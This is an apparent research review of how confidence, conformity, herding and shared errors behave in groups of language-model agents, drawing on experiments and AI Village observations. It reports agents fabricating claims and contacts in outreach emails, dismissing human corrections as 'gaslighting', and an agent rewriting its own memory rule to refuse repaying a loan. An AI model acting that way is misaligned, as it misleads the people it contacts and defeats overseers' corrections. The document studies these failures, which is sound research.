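A rise during a discussion could come from what the other agents wrote, from answering the same question again, or just from a longer context. Separating these causes requires agents that answer repeatedly without a discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included such a control. They used groups of ten identical agents, built on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B, and gave them difficult mathematics problems and difficult multiple-choice questions. All agents answered three times, under one of three conditions:

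- in the debate condition, an agent saw its own previous answer and those of the nine others, with their confidence and reasoning;
- in the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer;
- in the unrelated-text condition, it saw reasoning that other agents had written about different problems.

By the third round, agents stated almost the same confidence whether they had debated, corrected themselves or read unrelated text. For every model and both sets of questions, average confidence after debate was within 1.6 points of the average after self-correction and within one point of the average after unrelated text. Reading peers' answers to the question therefore did not make these agents noticeably surer than they would have been anyway.

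However, the test had little room to detect an effect, because between 78.5% and 95.6% of first-round confidence ratings, depending on the model, were already at the maximum of 100. After debating the mathematics problems, Ministral's agents were 98.1% confident on average and right 14.4% of the time, but they had been nearly as confident before the debate.

Debate made confidence less informative. After self-correction, agents with right answers were 2.5 to 9.3 points more confident than agents with wrong ones. After debate, the gap was smaller in all six comparisons. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which they say inflates confidence regardless of correctness. Their control suggests a simpler cause, the added text itself, because unrelated text shrank the gap by a similar amount, also in all six comparisons. This fits Rodionov and colleagues' finding that long irrelevant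 passages raised a model's confidence in an unchanged solution.

If confidence in these debates had been measured by agreement between agents, debate would have appeared to raise it more. On the multiple-choice questions, 90.1% of Qwen's agents gave their group's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. Their average stated confidence was only 1.6 points higher after debate, and the group's accuracy was six points lower. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) similarly reports that unanimous votes rose by 60 points while accuracy hardly changed.

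### Whether debate makes confidence more informative

A debate could improve calibration even if average confidence stays level, by raising confidence in right answers and lowering it in wrong ones. The results vary with the task and the number of rounds.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5.5 Chat, on whether a given text supports a claim. Three agents, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, judged the claim separately, read one another's arguments and judged it again. When a right verdict was paired at random with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time before the exchange and 60.6% after it, which is still not far above the 50% expected by chance.

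An agent's confidence in the second round correlated much more strongly with its confidence in the first (0.69) than with whether it was right (0.10). Verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those with 60% to 70% confidence. Ji also found that the agents' second-round arguments mostly stayed close to their first-round ones. Since all three agents used the same model and had the same evidence, they could point out details that others had overlooked but could not bring in a new source.

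*Refine and Align* (Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer gain on questions about images. Three interacting agents had a calibration error of 0.096, compared with 0.100 to 0.162 for single agents, so the advantage over the best single agent was tiny. In a separate test, adding rounds of debate raised the calibration error from 0.146 to 0.188, so the researchers settled on one round.

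In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026), whether debate helped also depended on the task. Two open models exchanged their reasoning once and answered again. To measure how useful the confidence was, the researchers discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. With stated confidence, debate raised this score by 8.4 points on the multiple-choice set MMLU and lowered it by 1.5 to 8.4 points on the other four datasets, which covered yes-or-no questions, hate speech and the stance a text takes. Accuracy changed in the same direction on all five datasets, so some of the change in the score reflects the answers themselves rather than the confidence attached to them.

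Elahi and colleagues also measured how much the evidence behind two debaters' confidence overlaps. As in the delivery example, two agents that agree and are each 75% confident justify combined odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, only if their evidence is independent. They raised the combined odds to a power $w$, where $w = 1$ would mean independent evidence, and chose the value that best fitted the results on separate questions. The best value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that median, the odds in the example would be about 4.2 to 1, or 81%.

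This directly measures how much error double counting adds, although it concerns a program that combines two confidences rather than a model that reads them. The researchers had already adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy, so ordinary overconfidence should explain little of the discount. With the discount, the calibration error of the combined confidence fell from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence.

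Agents in a debate often see one another's confidence scores, which can mislead them. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, found that when two debaters disagreed, their raw scores often failed to show which of them was better informed.

### Judges who take no side

Debate looks more helpful when we measure the confidence of a judge who reads both sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. After a debate, judges' confidence moved towards the truth by about 15 points on average, both for those who began with mainstream views and for those who began as skeptics. These judges were better calibrated than those who heard one adviser, but they were still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

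*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise found that debate made human judges more accurate while consultancy did not. The judges who had been least confident beforehand gained the most, and confidence after the debate was a useful signal of who was right. When several people judged the same debate and voted, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

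## Experiments on conformity and cascades in groups of models

An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others gave a different one, whatever their reasons. Conformity can turn one agent's guess into the stated view of several, even if no agent becomes more confident, and whoever reads their answers next may count them as separate sources. Researchers study conformity with a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used on people in the 1950s, in which a subject hears a group give an answer, often a wrong one, before giving their own.

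### Peers who mislead and peers who correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model answered, then read short messages from six invented peers, such as "I would go with (B)", and answered again with its first answer still in view. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong one.

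The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when peers were split and 62.9% when peers were unanimously wrong. When peers were unanimously right, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. The first increase is 47 percentage points and the second only 19, so Qu and colleagues conclude that peers mislead models more easily than they correct them.

The split group is a poor baseline because half its members already back the right answer and no wrong option has more than one supporter. Making the peers unanimously right adds three votes for the right answer, while making them unanimously wrong removes three and adds at least five for one wrong answer. The questions a model first got wrong are also likely to be harder, as the researchers point out.

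Two of the same researchers later used a more neutral baseline in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026). They tested six small open models, including the four from the earlier study. Before answering again, each model read either a plain request to double-check or six lines that all asserted one answer.

| What the model read | Correct answers abandoned when the lines were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines were right |
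|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check, no answer suggested | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders, no answer suggested | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is B", no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| "Person 1: The answer is B" | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers in conversational wording | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Compared with the plain request, named peers raised the share of abandoned answers by 56.5 points when they were wrong and the share of corrections by 55.8 points when they were right. The asymmetry almost disappears, even though the researchers had chosen the wrong option that the model found most likely. These models seem to follow a stated answer about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

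Conformity also makes errors look corroborated. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models switched 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to their peers' wrong answer when the peers were unanimous. Agents that began with different mistakes would then all report the same one.

### An answer without a speaker

The third row of the table shows Hu and Qu's main finding. Six unattributed lines led models to abandon two thirds of their correct answers, and labeling the lines "Person 1" and so on made them slightly less persuasive. Much of what researchers call conformity may therefore be a response to a claim in the context, regardless of who made it.

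The effect of the lines depended on how the prompt described them, however, so the models were not simply copying. In a test on two of the models, identical lines changed 97.0% of correct answers when they had no label and 98.9% when the prompt attributed them to a retrieved reference. They still changed 52.0% when the prompt called them an unrelated random string, which gave the models no reason to believe them.

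In Hu and Qu's experiments, the first assertion seems to have had most of the effect. A single unattributed line changed 91.6% of correct answers, but six identical lines changed only 74.7%. With named speakers the share rose, but only from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six. These results fit poorly with their working hypothesis that models treat repeated assertions as accumulating independent evidence, which would be double counting. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ten other participants were seldom much more persuasive than five, and in many cases less so.

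In the same paper, models readily adopted the group's answer when it was close to their own and hardly ever when it was distant. A series of small steps might therefore move a model further than one large step. Posts on a message board could have this effect if each went slightly further than the last, from "may be late" to "probably late" to "late".

### Changes a model would have made alone

Some answer changes that look like conformity would have happened without any peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o separately answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. They followed up on 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 answers to track. Each copy answered these questions again under three separate conditions: shown nothing from the others, shown the others' answers, and shown the others' answers and reasoning.

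In an experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents changed 37% of their answers without seeing any from their peers, 47% when they saw the peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw the reasoning. Without the first condition, the peers might have seemed responsible for all the changes. To isolate conformity, the researchers looked only at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same without peers. The agents switched 960 of these (29.3%) to a peer's answer when they could see it.

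Even 29.3% is probably too high, because GPT-4o does not always answer the same prompt in the same way. On another set of questions, identical first-round prompts produced different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. An answer that stayed the same in one trial without peers might have changed in another, and some of those changes would have matched a peer's answer by chance.

Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer, the researchers estimated that agents corrected 33% of their wrong answers when at least one peer was right, and gave up 24% of their right ones. But among the agents that were wrong and had kept their answer without peers, about half had no peer with the right answer.

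A correct peer also has more influence when other peers agree with it. When Hao and colleagues constructed groups of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the original groups, gains and losses cancelled out, so the majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the agents read one another's reasoning or only reconsidered alone.

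The researchers also tested whether empty explanations are persuasive. They gave models a peer's wrong answer with a bare claim that it was correct, with generic text that solved nothing, or with a plausible but false argument about the question. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.8%, 78.2% and 87.0% of cases, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 23.8%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so generic text persuaded it less often than the bare claim. The two models' rates can't be compared fairly, because the researchers had picked cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. Still, the generic text had opposite effects on the two models, which suggests that the post with a general paragraph on parts shortages in the delivery example would sway some agents and put off others.

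Bertalanič and Fortuna tested debate in teams of ten small agents. Debate raised agreement among the Qwen agents, and reading two peers led to nearly as much conformity as reading nine. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions barely changed. They abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones, but because about 60% of their answers were right before debate, the loss and the gain were each a little under eight percentage points.

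Ministral's agents did much worse on the maths problems, where they abandoned 70% of their right answers. In 100 runs the team reached the right answer by self-correction but not by debate, and in 56 of those runs most of the debating agents had started with the right answer. Persuasion may not explain all of this, because the researchers limited maths answers to 350 tokens, and the same limit had cut off most of Ministral's answers to the multiple-choice questions.

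### What happened to confidence

Most of these results concern the models' answers rather than their confidence. Hao and colleagues recorded token probabilities for the agents' first answers, but used them to predict which answers would change and did not report whether peers raised those probabilities. Three of the studies measured confidence after models had read peers' answers.

Qu and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. When models followed unanimous peers, their confidence fell by an average of about half a point, whether the peers were right or wrong. It fell slightly less among models that changed their answers after reading peers who were split. When five of the six peers had titles such as "research director" and endorsed the model's own correct answer, confidence stayed almost the same (−0.04), but it fell by 2.93 points when all six peers said they were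 unsure. The averages don't show how many models started at 10 and had no room to rise.

Hu and Qu measured token probability instead. When a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 before the switch and the wrong answer 0.92 after it. Its confidence barely changed, but because the new answer was wrong, the model became far more overconfident.

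Copying may account for some of that 0.92, since the letter had just appeared in six lines. To rule out copying, the researchers had the lines assert an option "E" on questions that had no such option, and only 15.2% of correct answers changed. But they measured probabilities only for the options that existed, so the test could not have detected a model copying "E". The drop caused by the random-string label is better evidence that copying isn't the only cause.

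Bertalanič and Fortuna found that models stated almost the same confidence after debate as after unrelated text (see the previous section). None of the three studies therefore shows that peers' agreement makes a model more confident, but in all three, many models started out nearly certain, which could make an increase hard to see.

High confidence did little to protect the models from peer influence. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) called initial confidence a key predictor of conformity because models were less confident on the questions where they sometimes conformed. In Hu and Qu's experiment, however, when an answer that later changed was compared with one that did not, the changed answer had started with lower confidence only about 62% of the time. Even when a model gave its correct answer more than 99% probability, the unattributed lines changed it more than half the time.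 The two findings are compatible, since a difference in confidence can be statistically clear but too small to predict individual cases.

### Why contradiction moves models more than agreement

These results seem to conflict with the two-turn experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. When they showed a model its own first answer but credited it to another model, the answer had no noticeable influence. In the experiments with peers, a model often changed its answer after seeing one credited to a peer.

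A likely reason is that the credited answer in the two-turn experiment matched the model's own choice, while most of the peers contradicted that choice. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model overreacted to contrary advice but not to agreeing advice. The number of peers cannot be the main reason, because a single named speaker was enough to change half the correct answers.

The results of Hu and Qu support this explanation. When the six lines repeated a model's own correct answer, the model abandoned it in 25.7% of cases if the lines had no speaker and 15.7% if they came from an expert panel, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check. Agreement therefore did not make the models more likely to keep their answers, and the extra text may even have made them less likely to.

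This suggests that other agents may contribute most to a confidence spiral when they change an agent's mind. The agent then states the new answer as its own, and in the two-turn experiment an agent's own earlier words raised its confidence. No study here followed an agent through both steps.

### Herding in an artificial song market

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the peers' answers or ended the exchange after a few rounds. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let hundreds of agents act in sequence, and each agent's choices changed what the next one saw. They adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets.

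The researchers generated 48 new songs so that no model could know them from training, and presented only titles and lyrics. Each agent received a short persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent took its turn.

For each of 13 models, they ran 17 separate "worlds":

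- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts;
- eight worlds of 720 agents who saw the counts, with the titles in random order (weak influence);
- eight worlds of 720 agents who saw the counts, with the most recommended titles first (strong influence).

The independent world shows which songs a model favours when it knows nothing about earlier choices. Hashemi and colleagues compared each of the other worlds with it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

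$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is song $i$'s share of the recommendations in a world with counts and $q_i$ its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares match. A song that rises from 2% to 20% contributes 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46.

Every model herded, with average divergence about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

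Unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same set-up, was modestly above the human level for reasoning models and more than twice the human level for the other models. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people.

Early choices often decided the outcome. The table shows how closely songs' shares under strong influence matched their shares in the independent world, and how closely the first 30 agents' choices matched everyone else's. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

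| Population | Correlation with independent world | Correlation between first 30 and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o | 0.673 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Later Gemma agents reproduced the first 30 agents' ranking almost exactly, although that ranking bore little relation to what Gemma agents chose on their own.

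Human herds partly corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, downloads matched the independent ranking more closely in the second half than in the first. Under strong influence, the average correlation rose from 0.575 to 0.660. For the models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models did not reliably correct themselves either, perhaps partly because they had strayed less and so had less to correct. Longer runs might have shown some correction.

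Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures only as a rough benchmark, because people listened to different songs, chose how many to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. At baseline, without counts, the models' recommendations were already much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads. This concentration may explain part of the gap, since the divergence grows quickly when a song with almost no independent share becomes popular.

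The experiment did not measure confidence, and no song was the correct choice. Agents could herd without changing their opinion of any song, because they could recommend only the four whose lyrics they had read, and the counts influenced which four they read. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs, herding decreased but the main patterns remained. Similarly, an agent that opens only the most popular posts on a message board never sees the evidence in the others.

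More capable models herded less in this task. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between divergence and scores on a general capability index was −0.85. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no such pattern in simulated social situations. The least capable model, GPT-4o-mini, conformed least, in 64% of cases, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest, conformed in 79%. Capability may reduce conformity more when a model can judge the material for itself, as with song lyrics, than when it must decide how to behave in a group.

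### Errors that models share

Agents can also agree without reading one another's outputs. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on the same game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If models make the same mistakes as readily as they pick the same names, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, even when each agent worked alone.

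In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining models' answers makes them more accurate. They asked five open models, of four to 235 billion parameters, 335 questions with two possible answers, 25 times each at two levels of randomness. They combined the answers by five methods, including a majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer, even with 125 votes from all five models. On questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance.

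On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, most models were right less than 30% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. This is partly because the exam's makers screened out questions that leading models could answer, but the result still shows that a large majority of models can be wrong together.

Two-option questions reveal little about shared errors, because any two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. Mathematics problems are a better test because they have many possible wrong answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at problems from the MATH benchmark where a model's most common answer was wrong, and found that this answer made up 65% to 87% of the model's wrong responses. When several models failed the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On the harder AIME problems, a model's errors were more spread out.

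Shared knowledge cannot explain all the overlap. The researchers also showed the models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a correlation as high as 0.35.

To see what shared errors do to the value of agreement, suppose each model is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. On 35% of questions, all the models get their answer from the same cause, such as a common error or fact in their training data. On the rest they answer independently. Any two models' errors then have a correlation of 0.35. If $n$ models agree unanimously, the chance that they are right is

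$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.7 + 0.65 \times 0.7^n}{0.35 + 0.65 \times (0.7^n + 0.3^n)}.$$

| Models in agreement | Chance of being right if errors are independent | Chance of being right with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 71.5% |

In this example, shared errors make unanimity among ten models weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between two. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so when ten models do, a common cause is the more likely explanation, and the group is then only as reliable as one model. Real models do not divide questions so neatly into those they answer independently and those on which they share an answer, and agreement would be stronger evidence if the shared answers were more often correct. But an agent that treated the ten unanimous models as independent sources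 would be overconfident by 28 points here, even if no model had copied another.

The models were much better at predicting one another than at recognizing when they were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked them what percentage of language models would give each answer, and these predictions closely followed the actual votes. The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was only weakly related to accuracy and about as strongly related to agreement. A confident answer may therefore show mainly that other models would say the same. The models never saw one another's answers, so the study did not test whether reading others' agreement raises confidence.

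### One liar or one informed dissenter

An agent that discounted every claim from its peers would avoid some of these errors, but it would lose information that only its peers have. Anthropic tested Claude models on both problems, scoring their decisions but not their confidence.

In the first experiment, a model acting as the listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that any source might be unreliable. The model could still identify the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict honest ones. Newer models did better. As the rate of lying rose, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

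In the second experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were spread among individual agents. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to share or use the information rather than from judging it badly.

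Greater scepticism helps in the first experiment, where the listener trusts a source it should discount, but hurts in the second, where the agents must let one member's new fact outweigh what everyone already believes. Anthropic therefore argues that no single level of scepticism can fix both failures. A rule such as "discount whoever disagrees with the majority" would discount both the liar and the informed dissenter. Scepticism also can't help when an agent never mentions its private fact, and the published scores do not distinguish this failure from cases where the agent shares the fact but the others don't believe it.

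The trade-off applies when an agent trusts every report equally, and the agent can do better by looking at what the disagreement is about. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about something they also observed. The informed dissenter usually reports a fact that nobody else has mentioned, and contradicts only the conclusion the others drew without it. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can improve at one task without getting worse at the other.

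## Observations of agents that share notes, message boards and the web

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled what the agents read. Agents in ordinary use decide for themselves what to write down, and may read it back weeks later. The AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025, provides a long public record of such behavior. Each agent has its own computer and can use the internet and a group chat. Staff set a new goal every few weeks, such as reducing global poverty, and mostly leave the agents to pursue it. By late August 2026, the AI Village had 27 agents, each built on a different model.

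Kozobarich, an outside observer, describes the agents' memory in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Every session begins with a prompt that includes the agent's memory file and recent chat. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file grows too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary. An agent that notices a discrepancy during a session can check its action logs. Several summaries later, it may see only a line such as "I verified before reporting", with no record of what it checked.

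Records like these can show that an unchecked claim persisted and that agents acted on it, but not that confidence rose, because they don't include measurements of it. To show that rereading a note caused an agent's behavior, researchers would also need a copy of the same agent without the note. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It has only one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory.

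Observers also tend to write up the striking failures, but sharing information sometimes helped. In a competition to win the most games, agents copied one another's choice of game and scored higher than they would have alone. When the staff reran it without a shared chat, each agent stuck with the first game it picked.

### A refusal that became an endorsement

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the Village's Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International replied. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, it sent separate refusals to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and it called this "social proof".

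Opus 4.1 had understood its own refusal correctly. Its memory file later held both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim, and the system put that file into every prompt. Over tens of emails, Opus 4.1 went from mixing the two to writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Kozobarich adds that the agents made a note to include the supposed validation in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

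The claim grew stronger with repetition and without new evidence, as it would in a confidence spiral. But these were promotional emails, and an agent can exaggerate in a sales pitch without believing what it writes. A second email campaign suggests that the agents did this. When they promoted a puzzle game to journalists, they had no misread reply to build on, and most were fairly accurate at first. After five to ten emails they were inventing facts anyway, such as that many teachers already used the game as a warm-up. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up user numbers, it mentioned in its visible reasoning only that such figures would "demonstrate relevance".

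The agents' exaggeration can therefore be explained without the false note, but the note probably explains why so many of them exaggerated the same thing. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie behind the emails. In a wider review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, the staff found 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so. These findings do not show what the agents believed in the many cases where they stated no intention.

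The agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The staff then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, which kept the claim from reaching more charities but did not correct the agents' notes.

### A contact list and a document that did not exist

While the agents were working on an earlier goal, organizing a live event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and told the other agents about it. Every agent came to believe the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. Staff removed o3 from the Village after months of similar episodes.

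Tekofsky suspects that such inventions often began as placeholders. When o3 lacked data, it filled in something plausible, such as a username and password for a Twitter account it had failed to create. When it later compressed its memory, it could lose the remark that the data was invented. If so, o3 only had to lose the reason for doubt, without becoming more confident in anything, as in the example of the supplier who "may be late".

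On another occasion, agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents took the correction as gaslighting. They pointed to their logs, which recorded a long search and much discussion of whether the document was real. Kozobarich observes that the logs showed only that the agents had searched. Every hour of searching had added text about the document, and the agents treated that text as a reason to trust themselves over the humans.

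Even after the correction, an agent wrote a history of the Village that described the incident as the moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A newcomer that read this history would learn the wrong lesson, but few agents may ever read it, because Kozobarich finds that agents rarely consult the onboarding guides and histories they write. Claude Opus 4.6 built an archive of 44,363 "rooms", and according to AI Village, many of the memories in it are distorted or missing. Errors in an archive do little harm if nobody opens it, but an error in the memory file can do more because the system shows the agent that file automatically.

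The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated a separate case in which many agents on a shared board acted on a mistaken belief about how their test was scored. Simon (2026) argues in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents' agreement on this belief grew without any new evidence.

### When agents doubted a true record

Unchecked claims can also make agents less confident in something true. In one Village game, agents built a video game together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip in references to eggs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped log, but several agents still began to doubt the evidence, and the one that had first noticed the confession apologized for "amplifying unverified information".

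In the same game, DeepSeek-V3.2 falsely accused GPT-5 of hiding an egg reference in its code. DeepSeek had converted the spacing of badly indented code into a string of E's and G's, but the code contained no such pattern. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that every other agent went along with the accusation and that GPT-5, which was never a saboteur, was apologetic. A reader who saw only the unanimous vote might count several judgments against GPT-5, but they all relied on DeepSeek's reading of the spaces.

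Both episodes resemble the experiments in which models backed down when contradicted, even when they had been right. The setting probably made this worse, because the rules gave agents good reason to suspect one another. In ordinary work, an agent that produces a log might find it easier to convince other agents.

### An adversary inside the computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked the wrong thing on its screen and recorded the result as a fault in the system. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe a week in which it led the other agents in the Village in documenting 26 supposed bugs. Some agents stopped attempting tasks because they had come to believe their computers were broken. The two observers do not present their account as rigorous, but they had followed the Village for many hours.

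In December 2025, the project's director explained that most of the problems were user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory that the named failures in its catalogue were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes a more extreme belief six months later, when Gemini wrote a manifesto listing "irrefutable proof" that a hostile, intelligent adversary was working against it through the system.

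By then Gemini was also treating success as evidence for the adversary. When a reworded web search worked, it concluded that the adversary was filtering its searches by keyword and that it had got around the filter. This violates the martingale property, which requires that if a failed search makes an adversary more likely, a successful one makes it less likely. An agent that counts both outcomes as evidence for the same claim can become more confident in it with every search.

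On 22 June 2026, the staff asked the other agents to help Gemini. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that may contain errors, describes how the agents persuaded Gemini to leave its firewall alone and run two simple tests, a basic connection test and a simulated program installation. Both worked, and Gemini formally withdrew its claim about the adversary. The staff said the whole change of mind took nine minutes.

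About fifteen agents had joined the effort, and several had told Gemini it was mistaken. Models often give up an answer when their peers unanimously contradict it, so social pressure may have helped persuade Gemini to retract its claim. But Gemini cited the two tests in its retraction, and they were the first evidence in the episode that did not come from anyone's interpretation.

The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, so notes can preserve corrections as well as errors. Gemini returned to its assigned goals, but it did not get better at diagnosing its mistakes and again blamed bugs for its misclicks.

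An agent can change a correction as it writes it down. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model in the Village, also rejected what the director said about the bugs and asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them, but the volunteer couldn't. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, Gemini 3 Pro then recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, without mentioning the director. The conclusion about the bugs was correct, but Gemini 3 Pro had no record that the director had been right, which it could have used the next time they disagreed.

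### A loan and a "pressure campaign"

In August 2026, a false interpretation spread through several agents' memories in about a day. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the currency of the prediction site Manifold Markets, and the loan was due on 7 August. floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a pseudonymous observer, reconstructed what happened from the Village's recordings:

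1. On the morning of 6 August, Opus 4.6 considered selling its positions at a loss because the loan was due the next day.
2. At 1:55 p.m., somebody broke into its account and sent most of its mana away.
3. At 3:24 p.m., GLM-5.2, whose goal was the wellbeing of the other agents, read several people's requests for repayment as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the group.
4. At 3:57 p.m., Opus 4.6 rewrote a rule in its memory file. The rule had been to ignore spam, and it now covered all pressure from the "loan campaign".
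5. The next day, it refused to repay the loan even if another user gave it the full amount.

A second agent, Claude Opus 4.5, then made a mistake that seemed to support the agents' beliefs about the campaign. It had passed on one of the repayment requests itself, but when it came across its own message on 7 August, it did not remember sending it. The message also contradicted what the agents now believed about the campaign, and Claude Opus 4.5 suspected that someone had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 took this as a further case of "Pattern 14", the agents' name for attempts to manipulate them. The agents had counted 58 instances by the afternoon of 6 August, and the supposed impersonation, which had not happened, was counted as instance 66.

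Numbering the cases made the pattern look increasingly well supported, but the agents were using the pattern to decide what counted as a case. Most of the later messages came from people who had a stake in the repayment, and some were offers of help. Once the agents had classified an ambiguous message as manipulation, they used that as a reason to classify the next one the same way.

Opus 4.5 also published an account of the refusal on its Substack, and three agents drafted a post that presented the impersonation as fact. An agent searching for the incident might find both texts and take them for independent sources, although both came from the same discussion in the Village. The observer published a correction with links to the recordings, so later readers can check the agents' version.

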